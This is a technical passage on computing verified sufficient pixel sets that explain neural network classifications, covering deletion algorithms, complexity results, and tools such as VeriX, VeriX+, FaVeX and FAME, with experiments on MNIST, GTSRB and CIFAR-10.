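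The table shows two runs on the five-pixel image with a = b = c = d = 1 and e = 0. The network computes a OR (b AND c) OR (d AND NOT e).

| Step | Order a, b, c, d, e | Pixels left fixed | Label guaranteed? | Reverse order | Pixels left fixed | Label guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | try freeing a | b, c, d, e | yes | try freeing e | a, b, c, d | yes |
| 2 | try freeing b | c, d, e | yes | try freeing d | a, b, c | yes |
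| 3 | try freeing c | d, e | yes | try freeing c | a, b | yes |
| 4 | try freeing d | e | no, keep d | try freeing b | a | yes |
| 5 | try freeing e | d | no, keep e | try freeing a | none | no, keep a |

The first run ends with {d, e} and the second with {a}. The algorithm discards a if it checks a before both b and c, or before both d and e, because the intact pair guarantees the label without a. Of the 120 possible orders, 64 produce {a}, 28 produce {b, c} and 28 produce {d, e}.

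The algorithm needs only one pass over the pixels because it never has to recheck one it has kept. If freeing a pixel breaks the guarantee, freeing it later would also break it, since more pixels would be free by then.

It must test each pixel with the pixels already freed still free. Changing any one or two pixels of this image leaves the label at 1. A program that tested each pixel separately and then freed all the harmless ones would therefore free all five and lose the guarantee that the label stays at 1. Freeing pixel a is harmless only while b and c, or d and e, hold their values, and it makes the other pixels more important.

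Ignatiev and colleagues use counterexamples to find a smallest sufficient reason. Each counterexample gives a contrastive set, which every sufficient set must overlap. The program repeatedly tests a smallest set that includes a pixel from every contrastive set found so far. The first one that is sufficient is a smallest sufficient reason, because every sufficient set must also include a pixel from each of those contrastive sets and so can't be smaller.

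On the five-pixel image, the program could proceed as follows:

| Candidate | Counterexample changes |
|---|---|
| no pixels | a, b, c, d |
| b | a, c, d |
| d | a, c, e |
| c | a, b, d |
| a | none exists |

After the fourth counterexample, a is the only pixel that belongs to all four sets, so the program tries {a} and succeeds. With hundreds of pixels, the number of rounds can grow exponentially. Each round involves finding a smallest set that meets all the requirements, which is NP-hard.

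### Reasons for pairs of MNIST digits

Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to distinguish two MNIST digits, such as 1 and 3 or 1 and 7. With the mixed integer solver, the deletion algorithm took about 53 seconds on average to find a reason. Logic-based solvers did not find a reason for any image within an hour.

The average reason size ranged from 46.4% to 80.3% of the pixels, with a mean of 63.92%, or about 501 of the 784. This is far more than the three pixels that Shi and colleagues found, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the deletion algorithm doesn't look for the smallest reason and every pixel can influence every hidden neuron in these networks.

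The blank margin of MNIST images may also make the reasons longer. A pixel that is 0 in every training image adds nothing to any neuron's total, so the training data provide no basis for correcting its weights, which can stay close to their random starting values. An unrestricted guarantee must still hold when all the free pixels in the margin turn white at once.

Ignatiev and colleagues tried discarding pixels from the top left corner down, starting with those far from the centre, and starting with dark ones. They suggest that the last two orders can give reasons that are easier to interpret, though the guarantee is no stronger. None of the reasons they show for a handwritten 1 follows the digit's shape exactly. They explain that a 1 often fits inside the area of a 3, so some pixels outside the 1 must stay fixed to rule out a 3.

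### How close to the smallest?

Bassan and Katz wanted to know how much larger a reason might be than the smallest one. Their program runs two searches in parallel. One of them, the upper bounding thread, runs the deletion algorithm, and the number of pixels still fixed is an upper limit on the size of a smallest reason. It first tries freeing the pixels that LIME ranks as least relevant. LIME scores pixels by testing altered versions of the image.

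The lower bounding thread searches for single pixels that can change the label on their own, then for pairs that can do so together. Every reason must contain all of these single pixels and at least one pixel from each pair, as we saw with contrastive sets. The lower limit is the number of single pixels plus the fewest others needed to include at least one pixel from every pair. If the program has a set of seven pixels and a lower limit of five, the set is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest reason.

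The method works best on images where changing one or two pixels can change the label. For the blank five-pixel image, a and d can each change the label alone, and b and c can change it together. The lower limit is therefore 2 + 1 = 3, which is the size of a smallest reason. For the image with a = b = c = d = 1 and e = 0, no single pixel or pair can change the label, so the limit is 0, which is uninformative.

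These queries are relatively easy, because all but one or two pixels stay fixed. But an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, so the lower bounding thread may not check them all.

Bassan and Katz also speed up the deletion algorithm in three ways:

- The lower bounding thread passes on its findings. The program keeps any pixel that can change the label alone without testing it again. If it frees one pixel of a contrastive pair, it keeps the other.
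- Binary search tests whole blocks of pixels. If a block can be free all at once, so can any part of it. If not, the program halves the block to find the first pixel that has to stay. Finding one such pixel among 784 takes about ten queries, so this works best when LIME puts most of the unneeded pixels first.
- The program reuses counterexamples. It sets the pixels that are already free to their values in a counterexample and the others to their original values. It then looks for single pixels that can change the label from there. Each one has to stay in the reason.

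Reusing counterexamples most increased the number of pixels the program could settle, while binary search helped most to shrink the sets quickly.

The MNIST network had two fully connected hidden layers, with 30 and 10 neurons, and labelled 96.6% of images correctly. Bassan and Katz chose the 100 images on which its top two scores were closest, and allowed an hour for each. Their program settled 40.4% more pixels on average than their implementation of the earlier method, and its final sets were 9.7% smaller.

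At the end of the hour, the sets were on average 1.61 times as large as the lower limit. Only 16% of the runs had finished, so most of these sets were sufficient but might still have contained unnecessary pixels. When two scores are nearly equal, many single pixels can change the label, which raises the lower limit. The ratio could therefore be much higher for images that the network labels confidently.

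On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, every run finished, and the average ratio was 1.19. That network was less accurate, at 87.6%. Its reasons tended to be larger, and the program found them more quickly.

### Bundles of pixels

Bassan and Katz also divided each image into bundles of related pixels. The program must either fix or free a whole bundle. The pixels in the fixed bundles always form a sufficient set, though some individual pixels might be unnecessary. Because the search has far fewer items to test, all the MNIST runs finished, in 115 seconds on average.

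The drawback of bundling is that it produces larger sets. The MNIST sets were on average 5.13 times as large as the lower limit for individual pixels, compared with 1.61 times without bundles, but only 1.49 times the lower limit for a smallest set of whole bundles. Bassan and Katz judged the resulting pictures easier to understand after looking at sample images, but they did not test this on other people.

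None of the MNIST networks in these two studies is convolutional. The same queries work for convolutional layers, since a filter also computes weighted sums, but these layers usually have many more neurons. A single 5×5 filter that moves one pixel at a time across a 28×28 image produces 24 × 24 = 576 ReLU outputs, while Bassan and Katz's whole network has 40 hidden neurons. Each output depends on only 25 pixels, so some outputs may be easier to bound. If max-pooling follows, the verifier must also account for which number in each block is largest.

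### Why the problem is hard

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard it is to check whether a set is sufficient and to find a smallest sufficient set. The results are for inputs whose values are all 0 or 1.

| Classifier | Is a given set sufficient? | Is there a sufficient set of at most k pixels? |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | polynomial time | polynomial time |
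| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that we can check quickly. Checking whether a set is sufficient is in coNP because one counterexample proves that it isn't, and running the network on that counterexample is fast. A "yes" answer has no such obvious proof, since it concerns every way of filling in the free pixels.

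Barceló and colleagues show that checking is at least as hard as any problem in coNP by using ReLU neurons as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT x, and max(0, x + y − 1) computes x AND y. These two gates are enough to build a network for any logical formula. The formula is true for every input exactly when the empty set of pixels guarantees the label 1. A fast way to check sufficient sets could therefore quickly recognise formulas that are always true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

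To find a smallest reason, we have to decide whether there is a set of at most k pixels such that, for every filling of the others, the label stays the same. "There is" followed by "for every" is the typical form of problems in Σ2p, a class one level above NP and coNP. Even if we could check any given set instantly, there would still be an enormous number of sets to choose from.

The hardness proof starts from a problem about an OR of several terms, each an AND of variables or their negations. Given one of these terms, the problem is to decide whether some set of k or fewer of its conditions is enough to make the whole formula true. Christopher Umans had shown this to be Σ2p-complete. Converting it to a question about an image is difficult because a sufficient reason could also include pixels outside the chosen term.

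Barceló and colleagues solve this by making k + 1 copies of the formula and requiring all of them to be true. The copies share the variables in the chosen term, but each has its own version of every other variable. A reason with k pixels can't include an unshared variable from every copy, so the shared variables in it must make at least one copy true on their own. Those variables therefore already solve the original problem.

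The difficulty remains when pixels can be any shade of grey. Bassan and colleagues use ReLU neurons to add a large multiple of |x − 0.5| to a network's output for each pixel value x between 0 and 1. This term is greatest when x is 0 or 1. If the multiple is large enough, the highest output always occurs at an image whose pixels are all 0 or 1. Finding the highest output over all shades of grey is then as hard as finding it for black and white.

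All these results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs are built from logical formulas, and a network trained on digits could be much easier to analyse. Barceló and colleagues mention this focus on the worst case as a limitation.

Worst-case Σ2p-hardness also doesn't show that a problem requires exponential time. Under standard assumptions, it rules out solving the problem with a polynomial number of verifier queries, but not with a number that grows faster than any polynomial and more slowly than an exponential. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) conclude from Σ2p-hardness that exponential complexity is unavoidable for a related problem, but the hardness result alone doesn't support that conclusion.

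### Networks that make short reasons easier to find

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easy for a single neuron because each pixel contributes separately to the total. Neural additive models keep this property but allow more complicated contributions, because they pass each input feature through its own small network and add up the results. Bassan and colleagues use this structure to find smallest sufficient reasons with few queries.

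They first estimate how far each feature could lower the total if it were free to vary. A verifier narrows the range for each drop only until it can rank the features, and it can work on all the features in parallel.

Suppose the total is 2 above the threshold and four features could lower it by up to 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.4. Freeing the last two lowers the total by at most 1.4, so the label cannot change. Also freeing the feature with a drop of 1.5 could lower the total by 2.9, which is enough to change the label, and freeing any other set of three could lower it further. The smallest reason therefore consists of the features with drops of 3 and 1.5.

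Once the features are in order, binary search finds the cut-off in O(log n) queries for n features, instead of one query per feature. On a breast cancer dataset, the method found reasons with an average of 4 features in 36 seconds, while the deletion algorithm took over 600 seconds and kept about 16. On FICO HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, the method again found smaller reasons but was slower than the deletion algorithm.

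Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This was much faster, but on two credit datasets, only 31% and 25% of the resulting sets were sufficient. Sampling missed values that mattered, even though each small network had only one input.

These experiments use tabular data and let the free features move only a limited distance. The method is less useful for images, because an additive model can't make one pixel's contribution depend on its neighbours. If the pixels are black or white, each small network has only two possible inputs, so with two labels the whole model is equivalent to a single neuron, which is a linear classifier. Linear classifiers make many more errors on MNIST than convolutional networks do.

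Refaeli and colleagues study models that add up functions of small groups of features. A network with one convolutional ReLU layer and a linear output is such a model, since it adds up functions of small windows, each nine pixels for a 3×3 filter. They prove that finding a smallest reason becomes Σ2p-hard again for groups of some fixed size. The theorem doesn't specify that size or require the functions to share weights, so it doesn't settle whether the problem is that hard for 3×3 filters.

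One of their solutions is to require a stronger guarantee, that the label stays the same even if a free feature takes different values in the functions that share it. In their example, two functions share one free feature. The first gives −2 when the feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while the second gives 3 and −2. Their sum is always 1, so the label doesn't change. But if the feature can be 0 in the first function and 1 in the second, both give −2 and the total is −4, so this method would reject the set.

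Any set that passes the stronger test is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may contain more features than necessary. In a convolutional network, neighbouring windows could have different values for the pixels they share, so the set might contain many extra pixels.

### Formulas instead of pixel sets

A sufficient pixel set fixes exact shades, which is restrictive for grey-scale images. In the two-pixel network, {x1} guarantees the label 1 only for images with x1 = 1. The condition x1 + x2 > 0.5 guarantees it for many more, including images where both pixels are mid-grey. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues look for more general formulas like this one in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

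The method starts with the original image and a proof that the network can't give it any other label. It then uses Craig interpolation to turn this proof into a more general condition on the pixels that still guarantees the label. The method doesn't test pixels one by one, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which pixels are deleted.

To make the proof easier, Kolárik and colleagues use the state of each ReLU neuron, active or inactive, for the original image. They fix some neurons in one state, so the solver doesn't have to consider the other, and for other neurons they tell the solver which state to try first. A proof that relies on a fixed neuron covers only images for which the neuron is in that state. For a first-layer neuron, this is a condition on a weighted sum of pixels, which a formula can express but a set of fixed pixels can't.

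They tested the method on MNIST and GTSRB traffic signs, and report that it is substantially faster than two earlier logic-based methods, especially for deep networks. It also extends to convolutional networks. However, the formulas are large and complex, and people need separate tools to turn them into something interpretable, such as a picture.

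## Guarantees limited to small pixel changes

Much of the recent work on ordinary networks proves something weaker than an unrestricted guarantee. Each free pixel may move only a distance ε (epsilon) from its original value, where ε is a fraction of the full range from black to white. A set S of pixels is sufficient at distance ε when:

```
for every image z:  if z_i = x_i for all pixels i in S
                    and |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all other pixels,
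                    then f(z) = c
```

All the free pixels can change at once. At ε = 0.05, a pixel with a brightness of 0.4 can take any value from 0.35 to 0.45, and a black pixel any value from 0 to 0.05. At ε = 1, the free pixels can take any value, so the guarantee is unrestricted. The limit is not useful for black-and-white images, because their pixels cannot change at all when ε is below 1.

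The two-pixel network from the previous section gives the label 1 when x1 + x2 is above 0.5. For the image with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, an unrestricted guarantee requires fixing x1. At ε = 0.4, the sum can't fall below 0.6, so neither pixel has to be fixed and the empty set is sufficient. Researchers call an image robust at ε when the empty set is sufficient. This image requires fixing x1 only once ε reaches 0.5.

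A set that is sufficient at distance ε is also sufficient at every smaller distance, because the guarantee then covers fewer images. As ε falls, the smallest sufficient set for an image therefore shrinks or stays the same size.

### Arguments for and against a limit

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, argue that unrestricted guarantees, which cover every possible input, are neither necessary nor realistic. Almost all of those inputs look like static, and a pixel may have to stay fixed only because some static that no scanner would produce could otherwise change the label. The resulting sets can be too large to be informative. Ignatiev and colleagues, for example, found sets averaging about 501 of 784 pixels.

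A limit also makes verification easier, because narrower ranges for the free pixels leave fewer neurons to split into cases.

The main difficulty is choosing ε. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten zero from MNIST. At ε = 100%, their program can free only some of the pixels. It can free more each time ε is lowered, first in steps of ten percentage points to 10% and then to 5%. At 1%, no pixel has to be fixed, because the network gives every image within that distance the same label. The explanation for the same image and label therefore depends heavily on the ε that the user picks. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the whole series as a colour map and letting users choose a value that suits their application.

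A small ε also excludes changes that happen in practice. At ε = 0.05, a black background pixel can only become a very dark grey, so the guarantee doesn't cover an extra stroke, a smudge or a different background. If 600 black pixels are free and each has 256 possible shades, the guarantee covers only about one in 10^777 of the ways to fill them in. Changing a free pixel by more than ε could still change the label. Shi and colleagues used their three pixels to draw a one that the network must label "zero", but a guarantee limited to such small changes can't be used this way.

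Even a slight change in lighting usually falls outside the guarantee. Wu and colleagues tested a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. They suggest that ε = 5% corresponds to modest changes, such as brightness varying with the weather. But the weather would also change the brightness of the fixed pixels, and the guarantee holds only if those pixels keep their exact values.

Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, that some errors matter much more than others. In their example, a network correctly labels a stop sign, and the label closest to overtaking "stop" is "no passing". A guarantee against every other label has to rule out "no passing" first, so it may show little about the more dangerous mistake of reading the sign as a speed limit of 60.

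The program ViTaX lets the user choose one rival label. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the change to that label, then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can change by ε at the same time without the rival's score reaching the predicted label's. The guarantee covers only the chosen rival, so a third label could still score higher than both. ViTaX reports the pixels that may change instead of those that must stay fixed, so its set sizes aren't comparable with the others in this section.

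### VeriX and VeriX+

VeriX, a program by Wu and colleagues, runs the deletion algorithm with a distance limit, using the Marabou verifier. The order in which VeriX tries to free pixels affects the size of the final set, so it first changes each pixel on its own and records how much the network's confidence in the label falls. For MNIST, it changes a pixel's brightness from x to 1 − x, because setting pixels to 0 would leave most of the background unchanged. It then tries to free the pixels in order, starting with those that had the smallest effect.

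At ε = 5%, the MNIST sets averaged 180.6 pixels with this order and 294.2 with a random one. The times were similar, at 175 and 157 seconds per image. On GTSRB traffic signs at ε = 0.5%, the order made less difference, and the sets averaged 357.0 and 383.5 pixels. The MNIST network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons each, and labelled 92.26% of test images correctly.

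When VeriX can't free a pixel, the verifier returns a counterexample in which that pixel and the free pixels have changed by at most ε. VeriX therefore ends with one counterexample for each pixel it kept, which proves that the pixel can't be dropped from the final set. Changing that pixel alone might not change the label, however.

This proof requires a verifier that always reaches an answer. Wu and colleagues also tried DeepPoly, a faster method that calculates bounds but doesn't split the problem into cases when the bounds are inconclusive. VeriX then has to keep every pixel that the bounds don't show is safe to drop. The sets are still sufficient, but their average size on MNIST rose from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels. On GTSRB it rose only from 357.0 to 385.2, probably because simple bounds are often tight enough at an ε of 0.5%.

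*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which is faster than VeriX and tests pixels in a better order. VeriX ranks pixels by the effect of a large change, even when ε allows only a small one. VeriX+ instead lets each pixel change by up to ε and calculates a lower bound on the label's score. It tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first.

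VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches and halves any batch that can't be freed, much as Bassan and Katz's program does. This gives the same set as testing the pixels one at a time in the same order, but the number of queries depends on how many pixels must stay fixed. An image with m pixels takes two queries if every pixel can be freed and 2m − 1 if none can, which is nearly twice as many as testing them individually.

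Within each query, the program checks the rival labels with the highest scores first, since they are the most likely to overtake the original label and the query is answered as soon as one does. Wu and colleagues report sets up to 38% smaller on GTSRB and times up to 90% shorter on MNIST.

### Pixels the verifier can't decide

On larger networks, verifiers often run out of time. The usual method then keeps the pixel being checked, so the final set mixes pixels that have counterexamples with pixels the verifier couldn't decide. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested this method on two convolutional networks, with three and seven layers, at ε = 0.25 and with a limit of 60 seconds per query. It found no counterexamples on either network, so every pixel it kept was undecided, even though it ran for about four hours per image on the larger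 network.

The program FaVeX puts undecided pixels in a separate group and lets them vary in later queries, so the search for counterexamples can change more pixels. FaVeX ends with three groups of pixels: those proved free, those with a counterexample and those still undecided. Fixing the last two groups guarantees the label.

| MNIST network | Undecided pixels in later queries | Pixels with a counterexample | Undecided pixels | Seconds per image |
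|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | stay fixed | 0 | 247.8 | 2,690 |
| 3 layers | may vary | 160.3 | 94.4 | 613 |
| 7 layers | stay fixed | 0 | 452.0 | 14,318 |
| 7 layers | may vary | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 |

These averages cover only ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger. The combined sets were up to 3% larger when undecided pixels could vary, but FaVeX found them in less than a third of the time and obtained counterexamples for nearly half the pixels or more.

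These counterexamples are weaker evidence than those from VeriX. They may change undecided pixels as well as free ones, so they don't prove that a pixel is needed once the undecided pixels are fixed. De Palma and colleagues give an example with a small network that classifies breast cancer data, using nine input features and ε = 0.6:

| Feature | If undecided features stay fixed | If undecided features may vary |
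|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | free | free |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | undecided | undecided |
| 8 | free | counterexample |
| 9 | undecided | counterexample |

With feature 7 fixed, the verifier proves that feature 8 can be free. When feature 7 may vary, the verifier finds a counterexample for feature 8, so FaVeX keeps both. The final set {6, 7, 8, 9} is sufficient, but the same verifier has already shown that {6, 7, 9} is also sufficient. This conflicts with the FaVeX paper's formal definition, which excludes sets from which the verifier could free another feature.

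FaVeX saves time by testing pixels in batches at first, as VeriX+ does, then switching to single pixels after the first batch it fails to free. It can also start its search for a counterexample from the image that came closest to changing the label in the previous query, varying only the newly added pixel. Finally, it can reuse the cases into which the verifier split the previous query, which helped on small networks but not on the two convolutional ones.

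On a fully connected network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, these changes cut the average time per MNIST image at ε = 0.1 from 183 to 21 seconds. The sets still averaged 70.9 pixels, because the order had not changed.

FaVeX orders pixels by how much each one could reduce the gap between the label's score and the closest competing class's score, whereas VeriX+ considers only the label's score. Neither order always produces smaller pixel sets. On the three-layer MNIST network, the sets averaged 247.4 pixels with the VeriX+ order and 254.7 with the FaVeX order. On traffic signs with the small fully connected network, they averaged 357.3 pixels with VeriX+, 352.3 with FaVeX, and 737.0 with the original VeriX order.

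### Freeing many pixels at once

Pixels that are harmless to free separately may not be harmless to free together. FAME, a program by Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids this problem by calculating a limit on their combined effect. For each rival label, it finds a weighted sum of the pixels that, for every image in a chosen region, is never less than the rival's lead over the original label. This holds even though the network isn't linear.

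Let b_i be the value of this bound for rival i at the original image. It is negative if the bound shows that the original label is ahead. Let c_ij be the most that pixel j can add to the bound by moving up to ε. FAME can free a set A of pixels together if, for every rival i:

```
b_i + (sum of c_ij over the pixels j in A) ≤ 0
```

Each rival therefore sets a budget of −b_i, and every free pixel uses up some of each budget. Finding the largest set that fits is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when there are several rivals. FAME instead repeatedly frees the pixel whose largest share of any budget is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the choice with two rivals and three candidates:

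| Pixel | Cost against rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost against rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| q | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| r | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees r and then p, which brings the two totals to 5 and 11. Freeing q as well would raise the first total to 12, which is over the limit, so q stays fixed. In the FAME experiments, an exact solver took roughly ten times as long for one round and freed fewer than nine extra pixels on average.

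The bounds become loose if every pixel may vary, so FAME calculates them for images in which at most m pixels change, and frees no more than m pixels. It tries different values of m and keeps the largest batch it finds. Then it recalculates the bounds with those pixels free and at most m others changing, and repeats this until it can't free another batch. It tests the remaining pixels individually. On a convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.05, a single round left 190.3 pixels fixed, while repeated rounds left 122.1 and took 5.6 seconds.

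The final set may still contain unnecessary pixels because the bounds were too loose to prove that they could be freed. On small networks, an exact verifier can test the remaining pixels using the VeriX+ method.

| Network | ε | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.05 | 280.2 pixels, 13.9 s | 224.4 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.05 | 159.8 pixels, 56.7 s | 113.5 pixels, 33.8 s |
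| GTSRB, fully connected | 0.01 | 313.4 pixels, 56.2 s | 332.7 pixels, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 0.01 | 338.3 pixels, 185.0 s | 322.4 pixels, 138.1 s |

FAME produced smaller sets on three of the four networks and larger ones on the fully connected traffic sign network. The averages leave out robust images, for which the empty set would be sufficient.

The MNIST network's two convolutional layers have no activation function, so together they only compute weighted sums of the pixels. This makes the network equivalent to one with a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons. De Palma and colleagues' three-layer network has thousands of ReLUs, which helps explain why it took so much longer.

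Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network, a ResNet, in which some connections skip layers. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The researchers set ε to 2/255, or about 0.008, and counted the three colour values at each position as one pixel, giving 1,024 pixels per image. VeriX+ with its exact verifier ran out of time or memory.

A single round of FAME freed only 5.5 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476.4, leaving about 548 fixed, and took 32 minutes per image. The reported average for the full procedure, which also tests the remaining pixels individually, is lower, at 240.8 free pixels. This last step can only add free pixels, so the two averages probably come from different groups of images. In both cases, about half the pixels or more stayed fixed, and without an exact verifier we can't tell how many of them needed to be.

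### Starting with a smaller network

Another way to save time is to check a simplified version of the network first. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave similarly on the images being considered. For example, suppose two sigmoid neurons always output between 0.9 and 1 and feed into the next neuron with weights of 3 and 1. Together they contribute between 3.6 and 4, so the simplified network can replace both with this range, which the verifier adds to the next neuron's bias.

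The simplified network outputs a range for each label's score, and the original network's score always lies inside it. If the lowest possible score for the original label is higher than every other label's highest possible score, the set is sufficient for the original network too. If the check fails, the ranges might only be too imprecise, so the program looks for a counterexample and runs the original network on it. If the label changes, the pixel has to stay in the set. Otherwise, the program restores some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time.

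Bassan and colleagues show that their method ends with the same set as the ordinary deletion algorithm when both run to the end in the same order, so its advantage is speed. On a fully connected network with seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, and with ε set to 0.01, it reduced the average time for an MNIST image from 208 seconds to 122. On two convolutional networks, the time fell by 36% for CIFAR-10 and 56% for GTSRB.

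When both programs were stopped early, the faster one, which increases the network's size gradually, had freed more pixels. After 100 seconds on MNIST, it had 204.4 pixels left on average, compared with 408.7 for the ordinary method. Keeping the network at one size throughout left more pixels than increasing it gradually. With 10% of the neurons, the program had 507.3 pixels left after 100 seconds because the ranges were too imprecise. With 90%, it had 372.7 left because it ran out of time. The best fixed size, 50%, left 285.5.

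### Why these sets are larger than three pixels

These studies report sets of 70 to several hundred pixels, even though a smaller ε should make it easier to guarantee a label with few pixels. Shi and colleagues needed only three pixels for an unrestricted guarantee.

| Source | Network | Labels | ε | Pixels fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | convolutional, step activations | 2 | 1 | 3, for one image |
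| Ignatiev and colleagues | one hidden layer of 15 or 20 | 2 | 1 | about 501 |
| Wu and colleagues, VeriX | two hidden layers of 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 180.6 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | two hidden layers of 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 224.4 |
| De Palma and colleagues | two hidden layers of 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | convolutional, 20 ReLUs | 10 | 0.05 | 113.5 |
| De Palma and colleagues | convolutional, 3 layers | 10 | 0.25 | 254.7 |
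| De Palma and colleagues | convolutional, 7 layers | 10 | 0.25 | 456.7 |

These results do not contradict the rule about smaller distances, which compares smallest sets for the same image and network. Nearly everything else differs between these experiments, including the images. Shi and colleagues used 256-pixel images from USPS, and the others used 784-pixel images from MNIST.

Shi and colleagues found a smallest sufficient reason, while the other programs look for a set from which they can't remove any more pixels. A set of this second kind can grow as ε falls. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when 10a + b + c − 10 is at least 0, and the image has a = b = c = 1, for a total of 2. The deletion algorithm tries a first, then b, then c. At ε = 1, freeing a could lower the total by 10, so a stays. Freeing b and c together could lower it by only 2, so the algorithm frees both and returns {a}.

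At ε = 0.19, pixel a can lower the total by only 1.9, so the algorithm frees it. That leaves a margin of 0.1, which either b or c could use up by moving 0.19, so both have to stay fixed. The result is now {b, c}, although {a} would still be sufficient.

The MNIST experiments show that this effect can be considerable. On the convolutional network with 20 ReLUs, VeriX+ alone kept 41% more pixels on average than it did after FAME, so its sets must have been at least that much larger than the smallest ones. We don't know how small the sets could be, because Wu and colleagues think finding the smallest set takes too much computation to be practical. But Bassan and Katz's lower limits show that the gap isn't always large.

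When a verifier can't determine whether a pixel is needed, the pixel stays in the set. For the seven-layer network, 249.3 of the 456.7 fixed pixels were undecided, and some of them might not be needed. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a compiled circuit, which can determine exactly whether any set of pixels is sufficient.

The number of labels also matters, since a set for a ten-digit network has to rule out nine other labels, compared with one for a two-label network. The binary spiking networks with 32 hidden neurons needed far more pixels for ten digits than for three. Two labels don't guarantee short reasons, though, since the networks that Ignatiev and colleagues tested also had two.

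The type of pixel and activation may explain more of the difference. A step neuron never outputs more than 1, so a few pixels can switch on a few neurons whose combined weight determines the label. A ReLU neuron's output keeps growing with its total input, so fixing one neuron does less to limit the influence of the others, and more pixels may have to stay fixed to keep the scores of rival labels down.

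Small changes to grey pixels also add up. If 600 pixels with equal weights each move by 0.05 in the most harmful direction, they change a neuron's total as much as 30 pixels going from black to white. A limit of 5% on each pixel can therefore still allow a large change in the total when most of the image is free.

Training can matter as much as these other factors. Three networks in the table have the same layout, with two hidden layers of ten neurons. The one with the smallest sets, at 70.9 pixels, also had the largest ε. De Palma and colleagues had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to push the weights of unhelpful pixels towards zero. Pixels with weights near zero are easy to free at any distance.

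Wu and colleagues' test of an image of the digit 0 at different values of ε is a fairer comparison, because the image and the network stayed the same. The number of fixed pixels fell as ε decreased, eventually reaching zero.

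## Sufficiency against chosen backgrounds, samples and realistic images

Proofs are slow on large networks even when ε is small. Many researchers therefore do without a proof and test what the network does when particular values replace the free pixels. They keep the pixels in S, take all the others from a second image z, the background, and run the network on the combined image (x_S; z). A set S is sufficient against a collection K of backgrounds when:

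```
for every background z in K:  f(x_S; z) = c
```

If K contains every possible image, this is the unrestricted guarantee. If K contains only one image, a single run of the network checks whether a set is sufficient, but the answer depends on which background is chosen. The table shows this for a network that computes a OR (b AND c) OR (d AND NOT e), applied to the five-pixel image with a = b = c = d = 1 and e = 0.

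| Pixels fixed | Blank background | All-ink background | Share of all 32 backgrounds that keep the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | 72% |
| b | no | yes | 81% |
| d | yes | yes | 81% |
| b, d | yes | yes | 88% |
| a | yes | yes | 100% |

Pixel d is sufficient against the blank and all-ink backgrounds but not in general, because a background with ink only at e changes the label to 0. Testing against the blank background misses this, since e is already blank in the original image. Against the all-ink background, no pixel has to stay fixed, because the network labels that background 1.

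### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, use a background in which each free pixel takes its mean value across the data. They preferred means to zeros, which affected predictions more.

Their method also requires the network to be confident in the label, as well as predict it. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels for which the network still gives the label a probability of at least τ when averages replace all the other pixels. For MNIST they set τ to 0.7. If an image made only of averages reaches the threshold, the method returns no set, because no particular pixel is responsible for the decision.

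The search has three steps:

1. Mask the pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal leaves the highest confidence, until none are left.
2. Restore pixels in the reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels are the first set.
3. Mask that set permanently and repeat the search on the remaining pixels, stopping when they can no longer reach τ together.

The first pass over a 784-pixel image takes 307,720 runs of the network, though a graphics processor can do many of them at once.

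We can try this on the five-pixel image with a blank background. We use the output neuron's total as the confidence, set the threshold to 0, and break ties alphabetically.

| Round | Order of masking | Pixels restored | Set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, e, b, c, d | d | {d} |
| 2 | a, e, b, c | c, b | {b, c} |
| 3 | e, a | a | {a} |

The image's sufficient reasons are {a}, {b, c} and {d, e}. The search finds the first two exactly, but it misses e.

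Masking has to continue to the end because confidence can recover after it falls. If a guarantee covers every possible value of the other pixels, adding pixels to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, but this isn't always true for a fixed background. For example, suppose an image has ink at a, d and e. Against a blank background, keeping only d gives the label 1, but keeping both d and e gives 0.

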